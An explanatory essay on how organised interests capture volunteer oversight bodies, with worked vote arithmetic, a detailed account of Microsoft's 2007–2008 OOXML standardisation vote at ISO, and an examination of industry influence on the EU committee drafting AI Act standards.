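# How organised interests capture volunteer and crowdsourced oversight bodies, and how AI's crowds could resist

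## What capture of a volunteer oversight body means

A volunteer oversight body is a group, open to outsiders, whose members make decisions that many other people rely on. Examples include committees that write technical standards, open-source software projects, the language editions of Wikipedia and public mapping projects. Most members work unpaid, though some have an employer who pays for their time. Capture is lasting control of such a body's decisions by an organised interest that uses them for its own ends, against the body's stated purpose. An organised interest is a company, a state, a political movement or an informal clique whose members act together towards a shared goal.

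Artificial intelligence now depends on crowds in several ways. Developers train and test their models using annotation, in which people label, rate or compare data. Some of this work produces preference data, which records which of two or more AI answers people judged better. Public websites let any visitor compare two models' answers and vote, and the operators turn the votes into rankings. In red-teaming, people test a model for harmful or faulty behaviour so that its developer can fix it. On the social network X, members of the Community Notes programme write and rate short corrections to posts. Some of these people are paid per task and most never meet, but each has a small share of power over a result that others will use, much as a committee member does.

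### Telling capture from its lookalikes

The most careful thinking about evidence for capture concerns government regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, turns "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone alleging capture should first give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

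Evidence of motive alone does not meet that standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did. Showing who gained is not enough either, because every regulation shifts income and so benefits someone. Carpenter and Moss accept that their demand for proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

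Part of this is easier for volunteer bodies, because an encyclopedia or a standards committee usually has a written purpose to judge its decisions against, while the public interest is always open to dispute. Intent is harder to establish, since many members use pseudonyms and plan elsewhere. For these bodies, the standard comes down to four questions: whose interest the decisions serve, whether people coordinated to get them, whether their control lasted, and whether dissenters could still win.

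These questions separate capture from several things that resemble it. One is a failed attempt. If forty employees of one firm join a society the week before a vote and lose, they have revealed their aim and the society's vulnerability, but they have not captured it. Another is lopsided membership. If eight of the ten people on a committee about bridge bolts work for bolt makers, the reason may be that few other people know about bolts. The imbalance creates a motive and an opportunity, but showing capture also requires decisions that depart from the committee's purpose and some sign that the eight acted together.

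People who keep losing can mistake honest disagreement for capture. It helps to check whether the winning side changes from one issue to the next, and whether its members argue from the body's purpose or only turn up to vote. Careless work also produces bad decisions, but its errors tend to fall in different directions, while captured decisions consistently favour one side. Even a consistent bias doesn't prove capture, because bored raters may all favour the longer answer, or the one at the top of the screen, without coordinating.

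Whether dissenters can still win is the hardest of the four to measure. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) offers indirect evidence. It covers 316 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators run each forum with little formal accountability, and compares periods of about five weeks. In a typical community with 0.10 complaints about moderators a day, the estimated chance of some change in the rules or the moderating team is 22 per cent; with 1.23 complaints a day, it is 38 per cent. The chance barely varied with departures of active users (32 against 33 per cent). Change was therefore more likely when there were more complaints, at least in large forums that had already had a public row. But these are correlations, and the changes counted include rules meant to silence critics.

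A wide margin of victory does not prove that voters scrutinised a candidate independently. Wikipedia's users vote in public, one after another, on who becomes an administrator, and *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) raises the question of whether a larger margin there reflects more independent scrutiny or just voters deferring to those who voted before them.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the captured regulation than with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. If a faction controls an encyclopedia's politics pages, the chemistry pages may still be sound, and readers would then want reform more than closure.

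### Why a few can beat the many

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why small groups so often outmanoeuvre large ones. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a shared interest does not by itself lead people to act on it. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), explains this by the share of the benefit each member receives. If two firms would gain equally from a favourable rule, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does alone. With ten firms the share is a tenth. With a million beneficiaries it is a millionth, and one person's absence makes no perceptible difference, so nearly everyone leaves the work to others. Large groups overcome this only with what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person did their part, such as a union's power to make membership a condition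 of employment. When stakes are unequal, the party with the most to gain may find it worthwhile to act alone.

In a volunteer body, a company delegate's salary is a selective incentive to read the drafts and sit through the calls. The people affected by the result might each gain a little from attending, but nobody pays them to do so.

George Stigler applied similar logic to the state in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Political decisions bind everyone, and everyone gets a vote, interested or not, but a person who stands to lose a few dollars has no good reason to spend an evening learning about the issue. One of Stigler's examples is the trucking law of the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for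 trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Stigler's name is associated with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in his article. Half a century later, an essay on ProMarket listed his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, as an overclaim. Carpenter and Moss also reject his method of deducing a policy's true purpose from its effects. The part of his theory that applies to volunteer bodies is the mechanism, in which small losses spread over many people go unnoticed and unopposed.

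Wikipedia doesn't fit a strict reading of Olson well, since a very large group of people built it with few of the incentives he thought necessary. In *The Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver argues that this can happen because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. A collective effort often needs only some minimum number of people to start, and a big university, for example, can find them more easily than a small one. Size also helps in defending such a body, because a large membership is more likely to include the few dozen obstinate people who read every change. Olson's argument therefore describes a tendency, which a body with enough such people can escape.

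Those obstinate people may themselves become a problem in time. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as a membership organisation grows large and complex, a small group of early members comes to monopolise power, and its interests drift away from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on wikis, websites that their readers can edit. They started with 76,473 wikis on the commercial host Wikia, took the top one per cent by number of contributors, discarded those with corrupted records, and followed the remaining 683 week by week up to April 2010.

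Wikis appointed new administrators less often as they grew. With about 2.7 times as many registered contributors, other things being equal, the odds of an appointment in a given week were 19% lower. On a wiki about Seattle, accounts and edits grew steadily for years, but the wiki added no administrators after late 2005. In larger wikis, administrators also did more of the editing on policy pages, relative to the total, and undid more of the edits of experienced contributors. These last two effects were small, at fractions of an edit per week on a typical wiki.

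The pattern is an average, and Shaw and Hill observe that some of their wikis looked markedly more democratic than others. Konieczny, who studied how Wikipedia makes decisions, found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there. A small group of long-serving members may also serve the project's purpose faithfully for decades, so rule by a few is not the same as capture. But where a dozen administrators decide everything, an organised interest only has to win over, outlast or replace a majority of them.

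### How many votes it takes

Low turnout has a similar effect where members vote. Suppose a society of 1,000 members settles a yes-or-no question by simple majority. If only 200 vote and they split evenly, one newcomer's vote decides the result.

An organiser can't count on an exact tie, so suppose instead that each of the 200 regular voters decides by tossing a fair coin. The gap between the two sides then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 votes. To win 95 times in 100, a bloc needs about 1.645 times that, or 23 people, a little over 2 per cent of the membership. If the regular voters split 60 per cent to 40 against the bloc, the gap is 40 votes and the bloc needs 41 people.

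| Turnout among 1,000 members | Regular voters | Newcomers needed for about a 95% chance, opinion evenly divided | Newcomers needed to overturn a 60–40 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 12 | 11 |
| 20% | 200 | 23 | 41 |
| 50% | 500 | 37 | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 52 | 201 |

In the evenly divided society, the bloc an organiser needs grows only with the square root of turnout, so raising turnout from 200 people to all 1,000 little more than doubles it. Against a settled majority, the required bloc grows in direct proportion to turnout. High turnout therefore protects a body well if its members broadly agree, but rather poorly if they are evenly split. The statistician Gelman, who studied coalitions among existing voters, also found a square root relationship. In a simple model, the coalition size that best serves its own members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters,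 or 20 people in an electorate of 200. Real voters talk to each other and swing together, so results are less predictable than coin tosses and a cautious organiser would want a larger bloc.

Turnout of this order occurs in practice. At the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the volunteer-run non-profit behind a large fan-fiction archive, 2,197 of 15,138 eligible voters took part in the 2025 board election (OTW, 2025). That was 14.5 per cent, down from 22.8 per cent the year before. Under the coin-toss model, about 77 coordinated voters, or half of one per cent of the electorate, would have a 95 per cent chance of winning an evenly divided yes-or-no question. This means OTW is exposed to capture, but it is not evidence that capture has happened. Turnout was much higher at the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet development, as Olson would have expected. Its chapters,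 which are few and already organised, elect a trustee, and *Final Results of the 2025 Internet Society Board of Trustees Elections* (Biaou, 2025) reports that 113 of the 121 took part.

### False identities, packing and slow infiltration

The arithmetic so far is based on 23 newcomers being 23 different people, but online they may be one person with 23 accounts. A sockpuppet is an extra account whose owner pretends to be somebody else. A Sybil attack is the creation of many identities to gain more influence than one person is meant to have. The term "Sybil attack" comes from research on computer networks that guard against hostile machines by giving the same job to several machines, a safeguard that fails if those machines are really one.

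Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved how hard it is to stop one attacker from posing as many participants. Without a central authority that vouches for identities, a system can test newcomers directly, for instance by setting each a puzzle that uses up computing power. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. The system must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can solve puzzles one after another under any number of names. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If the rules require five vouchers, an attacker who already has five accepted identities can admit any number more. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under assumptions that no large system meets.

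The proof concerns machines, but the same difficulty applies to people who know each other only by account names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the problem, and this requires someone who can ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity. For a volunteer project, that means checking documents, which costs money and drives away contributors with good reasons to stay anonymous.

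Perfect identity checks would not stop an organiser from enrolling 23 real friends. Packing means enrolling many allies shortly before a decision in order to win it. It is quick but easy to notice, since 23 new members in a month stand out in a society that normally gains five. Slow infiltration means gaining positions or numbers over months or years, mostly by doing ordinary work that looks useful. Two recruits a month would supply the same 23 votes within a year and would barely show in the membership figures. Infiltrators may not need the votes if their work earns them the right to approve changes or discipline other members, as administrators could during the roughly ten-year takeover of Croatian Wikipedia.

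A record of good behaviour offers limited protection against capture. According to *SybilGuard* (Yu and colleagues, 2008), reputation systems fail against Sybil attacks because false identities can behave well at first, then do far more damage than they contributed. Choosing judges by lot makes it harder to direct allies to a particular decision, but it helps much less once the pool of judges has itself changed.

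Slow infiltration also makes capture hard to date. In *Rethinking MSIs*, Tweedie and Giannini argue that companies gradually took control of many multi-stakeholder initiatives, voluntary bodies in which firms and campaigners jointly set human-rights standards. Borrowing from a study of how democracies decay, they say that "no single moment" marks the point of capture. They write as advocates, and Giannini co-founded a group critical of these initiatives. They concede that many colleagues dispute how far the capture goes. That dispute is hard to resolve when each step was within the rules. An investigator has to examine years of decisions together to see whether they tend to favour one side and whether the people behind them were coordinating.

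## The vote on Microsoft's document format at ISO, 2007–2008

Packing is easier to date than slow infiltration, and a well-documented case took place in Sweden over about two weeks in August 2007. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards institutes, was deciding whether to make Office Open XML (OOXML) an international standard. Microsoft had developed this file format for its word-processing, spreadsheet and presentation software. A working group at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) had to decide how Sweden would vote.

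A good deal of money depended on the vote. ISO had approved the OpenDocument Format (ODF), a rival to Microsoft's OOXML, in 2006, and some governments were starting to require recognised standards for official documents. If ISO approved OOXML too, Microsoft could keep selling to them without adopting ODF. Opponents, including IBM, Google and free-software groups, argued that the 6,000-page specification was too long and too closely tied to Microsoft's own programs for anyone else to implement fully. Supporters said OOXML would preserve two decades of existing documents.

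### How the fast track worked

Only countries can vote at ISO, and each has one vote. Its national standards body casts that vote, usually on the advice of a committee of interested firms, public agencies and other organisations. (The European committee that is writing AI standards also works through national bodies.) Microsoft first took its format to Ecma International, an industry association, which adopted it as a standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Ecma was entitled to use JTC 1's fast track, in which national bodies receive a finished standard, review it for a month and then have five months to vote.

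Countries belonged to JTC 1 either as participating members, which had a duty to vote and contribute, or as observers. For approval, at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members had to be positive, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be negative. An observer that upgraded to participating member therefore gained a vote in the first test, which was the harder one. Abstentions were excluded from both calculations (Edge, 2007, *OOXML loses a battle*), so a country that abstained instead of voting no made approval easier.

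If a draft failed, the national bodies would meet to discuss changes and could then change their votes. If it failed again, the fast track ended, although Ecma could start over under the ordinary, much slower procedure.

### The Swedish vote

SIS members had discussed the format for six months, and most of the working group seemed likely to reject it, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). Any company could still join the group. A small company paid 2,000 kronor for SIS membership and 15,000 for a place in the group, about $2,500 in all.

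*Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reported that the number of voting members rose from 9 to 34 in the two weeks before the meeting on 27 August. The Swedish branch of FFII, which campaigned against the format, counted 23 newcomers, around 20 of them Microsoft partners (*Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden*, Linux Pro Magazine, 2007). The blog post *hijacked ooxml vote* names 18 of the newcomers, all partners. Marcus Rejås, a consultant and free-software advocate in the group, told The Local that many had signed up as the meeting began. He and several others walked out in protest. Those who stayed voted 25 to 6 in favour, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote*.

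The newcomers very probably decided the vote, though not exactly as McNevin describes. McNevin says that all 23 were Microsoft partners who voted yes, and that the nine original members cast the six no votes and three abstentions, but there were 25 yes votes. Erika Messing, a spokeswoman for SIS, also told The Local that "both sides joined very late". Even if only 20 of the newcomers were partners, and all 20 voted yes, the other votes were five for and six against, and the people who had walked out were also opponents. If all 23 newcomers paid the small-company rate, their fees totalled about $57,000.

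Critics also accused Microsoft of buying the votes. An employee of its Swedish branch had emailed partner companies telling them they were "expected" to join SIS, attend the meeting and vote yes. They would pay their own fees, but Microsoft would later reward them with "market assistance" and extra support.

Jason Matusow, Microsoft's corporate standards director, gave the company's account in a blog post, *Open XML*. One employee wrote to two partners, against company policy, and within hours phoned and emailed both to tell them to disregard the message. Managers then informed SIS. Matusow maintained that the email did not affect the vote, and that IBM had been calling many of the same firms to urge them to join and vote no. Google had also joined late.

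Matusow wrote that Microsoft's local team had contacted partners and encouraged them to join, so the coordination is not in dispute. It remains uncertain whether the promised reward influenced any of them, since a firm that earns its living from Microsoft's products has a reason to help without one.

On 30 August the board of SIS annulled the vote. According to its press release, translated by OS2World (2007), one participant had apparently cast more than one vote, when the rules allowed only one each. The board said it was taking no position on the format. It did not object to participants joining just before the vote, which broke no rule. "Our rules do not prevent that," Messing said. If nobody had voted more than once, Sweden's yes would presumably have stood.

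Sweden abstained because the working group could not agree on a new meeting before the international ballot closed on 2 September, according to wictorwilen.se's *sweden abstains from voting for ooxml confirmed*. Edge still considered this a gain for Microsoft, because Sweden would have voted no without the newcomers.

### The late upgrades and the two international votes

A similar rush took place internationally. In the last two weeks of the ballot, eleven observer countries became participating members of JTC 1, which previously had 30, according to eWeek. Computerworld's *Critics* lists the eleven as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. JTC 1's secretary confirmed that all of them could vote. Nine voted yes, one voted no and one abstained.

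The draft failed anyway, because it missed both thresholds for approval. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces ISO's announcement that 53 per cent of participating members' votes were positive and 26 per cent of all votes were negative.

National bodies had sent 3,500 comments with their votes. The organisers merged these into just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008. Delegates discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities and settled the rest by vote. Edge had warned that more observers might upgrade for this second round, now that the format's supporters knew roughly how many votes they needed. The rules prevented late upgrades from counting. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Draft Agenda DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting 2008-02 in Geneva, Switzerland* (2007), only bodies that had answered the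 September ballot could attend or change their votes, and each kept the membership status it had held then.

After the Geneva meeting, the national bodies had 30 days to reconsider their votes. ISO (2008) then announced that the format had passed, with 75 per cent of participating members' votes in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) lists participating members' votes by country, so readers can work out what the late upgrades contributed.

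| Participating members | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17 yes, 15 no (53% yes) | 24 yes, 8 no (75% yes) |
| The 11 late upgrades | 9 yes, 1 no | 8 yes, 2 no |
| The other 30 | 8 yes, 14 no (36% yes) | 16 yes, 6 no (73% yes) |

The remaining members in each row abstained. In September the late upgrades raised the yes share from 36 to 53 per cent, which was not enough to change the outcome. In March the format would have passed without them.

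### Whether packing decided the result

The deciding votes came from countries that had been participating members all along. Effi (2008), a Finnish digital-rights group that opposed the format, counted seven participating members that had switched from no to yes: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. If three of the seven had stayed at no, the yes share would have been 21 out of 32, or 65.6 per cent, and the format would have failed.

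One explanation for the changed votes is that the text had improved. ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML* reported that the revisions swayed several countries, including Denmark and the Czech Republic. In the United States, which voted yes both times, the standards agency NIST also said it supported approval because of the modifications made in Geneva. FFII blamed the changed votes on committee stuffing in several countries and pressure from government ministers.

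The critics' best evidence comes from Norway. Its technical committee had grown from six or seven members to about 30, yet most of them still wanted to vote no. The management of the Norwegian standards body overruled them and voted yes, so packing the committee doesn't explain the result. The committee asked ISO to annul the vote. In Britain, campaigners asked the High Court to review the national body's change of vote, and the judge found no arguable breach of procedure.

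Norway alone could not have changed the result, because 72 per cent of the votes would still have been positive if it had voted no. Sweden's vote was not decisive either. A Swedish yes in September would still have left the draft short on both tests, and a Swedish no in the final count would have cut the approval rate only to about 73 per cent. To establish that Microsoft captured the final vote, a critic would have to show improper influence in at least three of the seven countries, and the public evidence doesn't show that.

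Whether Microsoft arranged the eleven upgrades is also unproven. Edge called them fishy but wrote that the company's role could "only be speculated upon". The upgraded countries' later votes don't suggest firm control, since Venezuela switched from yes to no in March and Turkey from yes to an abstention. Effi found in 2007 that countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to vote yes, but that correlation disappeared in the 2008 vote, and it was not evidence of how any particular country decided.

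The format drew in many countries besides the eleven. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arene. Le cas du XML* (2009), a French study of the contest, finds that 53 of the 87 national bodies taking part in the September ballot had not voted in the earlier one on ODF. Some of that increase is to be expected when a technical question becomes a public dispute. Tom Robertson, Microsoft's general manager for standards, likened the company's recruitment to a voter registration drive and argued that most standards bodies had an "old guard" in need of renewal. His comparison is less convincing because the new voters took no interest in anything else.

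### The stalled work of SC 34

Many of the new participants had also joined SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee responsible for document formats. Its other work included RELAX NG and Schematron, two languages for checking that a file has the right structure. Under JTC 1's rules, a ballot counted only if at least half of the participating members returned a vote, even if only to abstain. The rule was meant to stop anything becoming a standard without adequate interest and review, but it also allowed members to block work by not responding.

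After 2 September, the subcommittee's ballots repeatedly drew too few responses. Ken Holman, who managed its secretariat, sent members weekly reminders, which Updegrove reprinted in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007). At the end of September, with two ballots about to close, Holman had received responses from 7 of the 38 participating members and needed 20. Eight of the 38 had upgraded to participating status late, and they did not respond to a later ballot either. Without them, two thirds of the other 30 members had to respond, whereas about half had been enough before the eight upgraded.

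Martin Bryan, who was stepping down as head of one of SC 34's working groups, described the effect that November in *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1/SC34/WG1* (2007). He wrote that about half of all participating members and some 66 per cent of the new ones were ignoring their duty to vote. His group had to repeat ballots on standards that it should have finished by December. He complained of "standardization by corporation" and advised his successor to consider moving the work to another organisation.

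Two specialists with ties to opposing sides disputed how much of this was the newcomers' fault. Andrew Updegrove was a lawyer whose firm represented OASIS, the consortium behind ODF. Rick Jelliffe was an XML expert whom Microsoft had offered to pay to correct Wikipedia articles about its format. Jelliffe examined one failed ballot and found that its absentees included 12 countries that had voted for OOXML and 9 that had voted against, so he judged both sides "equally slack". Updegrove replied in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due* that the older members had always skipped some ballots, but about 90 per cent of ballots had still reached the threshold. He attributed the change to the newcomers who did not vote.

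Jelliffe then looked further back, at 21 other countries that had joined since mid-2006. For 11 of them, he could find no record of a vote on any draft except OOXML, and those 11 had split evenly on the format. Both men have a point. Countries on both sides had been joining for a single vote since the contest between the two formats began, but the last eight to join left an already weak committee unable to function.

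The stall was temporary. In December 2007, delegates from 15 national bodies met in Kyoto and moved projects from all three working groups forward (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34, 2007). None of the eleven countries that had upgraded their membership shortly before the vote attended.

### What changed afterwards

SIS changed its rules so that a company must have belonged to a technical committee for at least three weeks before it can vote there. The rules also state explicitly that each company has one vote. The blogger who reported this in wictorwilen.se's *aftermath of swedish ooxml vote* liked the idea but suspected that the stuffing would just begin three weeks earlier. A short waiting period gives existing members time to notice a surge and recruit allies of their own, but it does little to stop an organiser who knows the date of the vote.

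Updegrove discussed stricter rules with his readers and found a drawback in each. If new members had to wait six months, people with a genuine interest who heard about a standard late would have no say. One reader proposed capping committee growth at a quarter per year. Updegrove objected that most developing countries were only starting to take part in standards work, and that a cap would entrench existing members.

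ISO's directives already covered members that stopped voting. A persistently inactive participating member was supposed to receive a reminder and, if it gave no satisfactory answer, become an observer. Bryan wanted ISO to tighten this rule and enforce it. In 2006, before the surge, a JTC 1 working group had asked whether the response threshold should apply to every kind of ballot.

EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007) quotes an open letter from Geir Isene, the head of a software company, urging ISO to set and enforce rules for how each country's national body decides its position. In 2008 the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Microsoft's format. ISO's secretary-general advised against taking the appeals further, arguing that the process had followed the rules and that national bodies had voted "under their own responsibility".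 ISO and IEC did not proceed with the appeals. *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration* (2008) describes the joint declaration in which public IT agencies from six countries protested against that decision.

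## The committee writing Europe's AI standards

Critics say that large technology companies have more people, money and experience on the committee writing Europe's AI standards than anyone else. This is a slower kind of advantage than the rush of Microsoft partners into the Swedish working group. The committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), is drafting the technical standards that will accompany the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, set it up in June 2021. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards institutes.

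### Why its standards carry legal weight

The AI Act places demanding duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in education, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. Providers must, for instance, manage risks and make their systems transparent and accurate. The Act states these duties broadly. Article 9, for example, requires any risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable" but sets no threshold. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC to work out the technical detail.

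Companies don't have to follow the resulting harmonised standards. But once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers, according to the Commission's revised request. Most providers will assess their own compliance, so following the standard is their easiest route to market. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

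Harmonised standards have mostly dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act extends them to fundamental rights, including protection against discrimination. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret such rights. How much bias a hiring system may show is partly a political question, so laboratory tests alone cannot settle it.

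### Who takes part, and what it costs

Much of what outsiders know about the committee comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The investigation draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, some of them anonymous.

Experts usually join through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. They or their employers pay its membership fee and ask for a place in its delegation. JTC 21's working groups write the drafts by consensus, and the experts in them speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts, following positions that each country's "mirror committee" has agreed. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the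 national bodies.

EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They receive EU grants but have no vote.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and a multinational can easily afford the membership fees. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels, but time may be the larger obstacle. One non-profit's representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers on the committee, said that attending meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few people writing,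 an employer that can pay one person to do it full time gains far more influence than one would expect from the membership list.

The grants offset some of this. On average the EU gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. These sums have to cover the groups' work on every kind of standard, from machinery to AI.

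### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people identified as participants, by themselves or by others, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent), 13 from civil society (9 per cent) and 29 from other categories. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each for Microsoft and IBM.

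The researchers could not confirm every person's membership, and they acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The Commission had told them more than 200 experts were involved. They saw no reason to think some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but a consultant looking for clients surely has more reason to do so than a civil servant. If the true total was 200 and none of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies, the corporate share would fall to 39 per cent. If all of them did, it would rise to about 68 per cent.

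The European Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share of the committee. In January 2025 it told the researchers that industry still made up the majority of participants, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

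Both statements could be true if membership changed between the two counts, or if the counts classified consultants differently. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share in the LinkedIn count is 38 per cent. Whether a consultant counts as independent depends on who is paying, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to disclose their clients.

Published membership lists of national committees provide firmer evidence. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, and civil society made up 4 per cent. More than half of the British committee's 89 members came from industry, and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Since these committees decide how their countries vote, their make-up probably matters more than the number of experts in JTC 21's meetings.

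Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, so leading these delegations does not give Microsoft their votes. But the head can choose when to speak and how firmly to press a point.

### What the drafts show

A corporate majority alone does not prove capture, so it matters whether the drafts favour the companies at the expense of the AI Act's purpose. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so the best public evidence about their content comes from two disputes over texts written elsewhere.

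Both texts came from SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and the IEC run jointly. Agreements between the European and international bodies favour adopting international standards when they meet European legal requirements. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. An expert active on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make it the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

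Other experts objected that the standard dealt with organisations and their processes, while the Act regulates products. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and diverge where necessary. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

The other dispute was over the word "risk". SC 42's standards use a definition that includes risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under SC 42's definition, a firm could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own lost profits. According to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition at SC 42 until JTC 21 considered it as a basis for regulation.

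Two people also described signs of coordination. One anonymous expert said that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment from a company colleague in another country's delegation. This is weaker evidence than the email to Microsoft's Swedish partners, because nobody has published instructions from an employer.

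On the evidence so far, companies tried to steer the standards and had enough participants to be heard, but they did not control the outcome. Objectors stopped the committee from adopting ISO/IEC 42001 wholesale, and the Commission sided with them. This is evidence against capture, but companies may still have succeeded on points that attracted less attention. More than a third of the standards in development were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts, and six of the seven international texts with a named editor had one from a company. Whoever writes the first draft decides what others have to argue against, and a small organisation can contest only a few clauses.

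Some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delays because they preferred standards to be written at the international level. No document supports this, and disagreement over a difficult text could also explain a year of argument.

### The Commission's defence

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described a much more active role. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, including five from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not vote or write the text.

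In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against a checklist. Its criteria include, for example, whether a requirement is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. The reviewers found faults in the technical requirements' level of detail, in how the standards fitted together, and in their structure and scope. A lack of detail would suit companies that prefer advice on best practice to enforceable rules, but the Commission did not say that the faults favoured anyone.

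The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard, which would give no presumption of conformity. It has already ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard's concept of risk differs from the law's. The Commission previously used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards in other fields, but it will use its own staff for AI. This avoids a conflict of interest, because EY works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. EU governments and the European Parliament can still formally object after the Commission cites a standard.

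The power to refuse a standard gives the committee a strong reason to stay close to the law, but it has two weaknesses. First, officials will be reluctant to refuse a standard that is already late, because that would leave companies without the guidance they have been waiting for. Second, because the reviewers compare each draft with the Act, a lenient draft and a strict one might both pass where the Act asks only for an "acceptable" level of risk.

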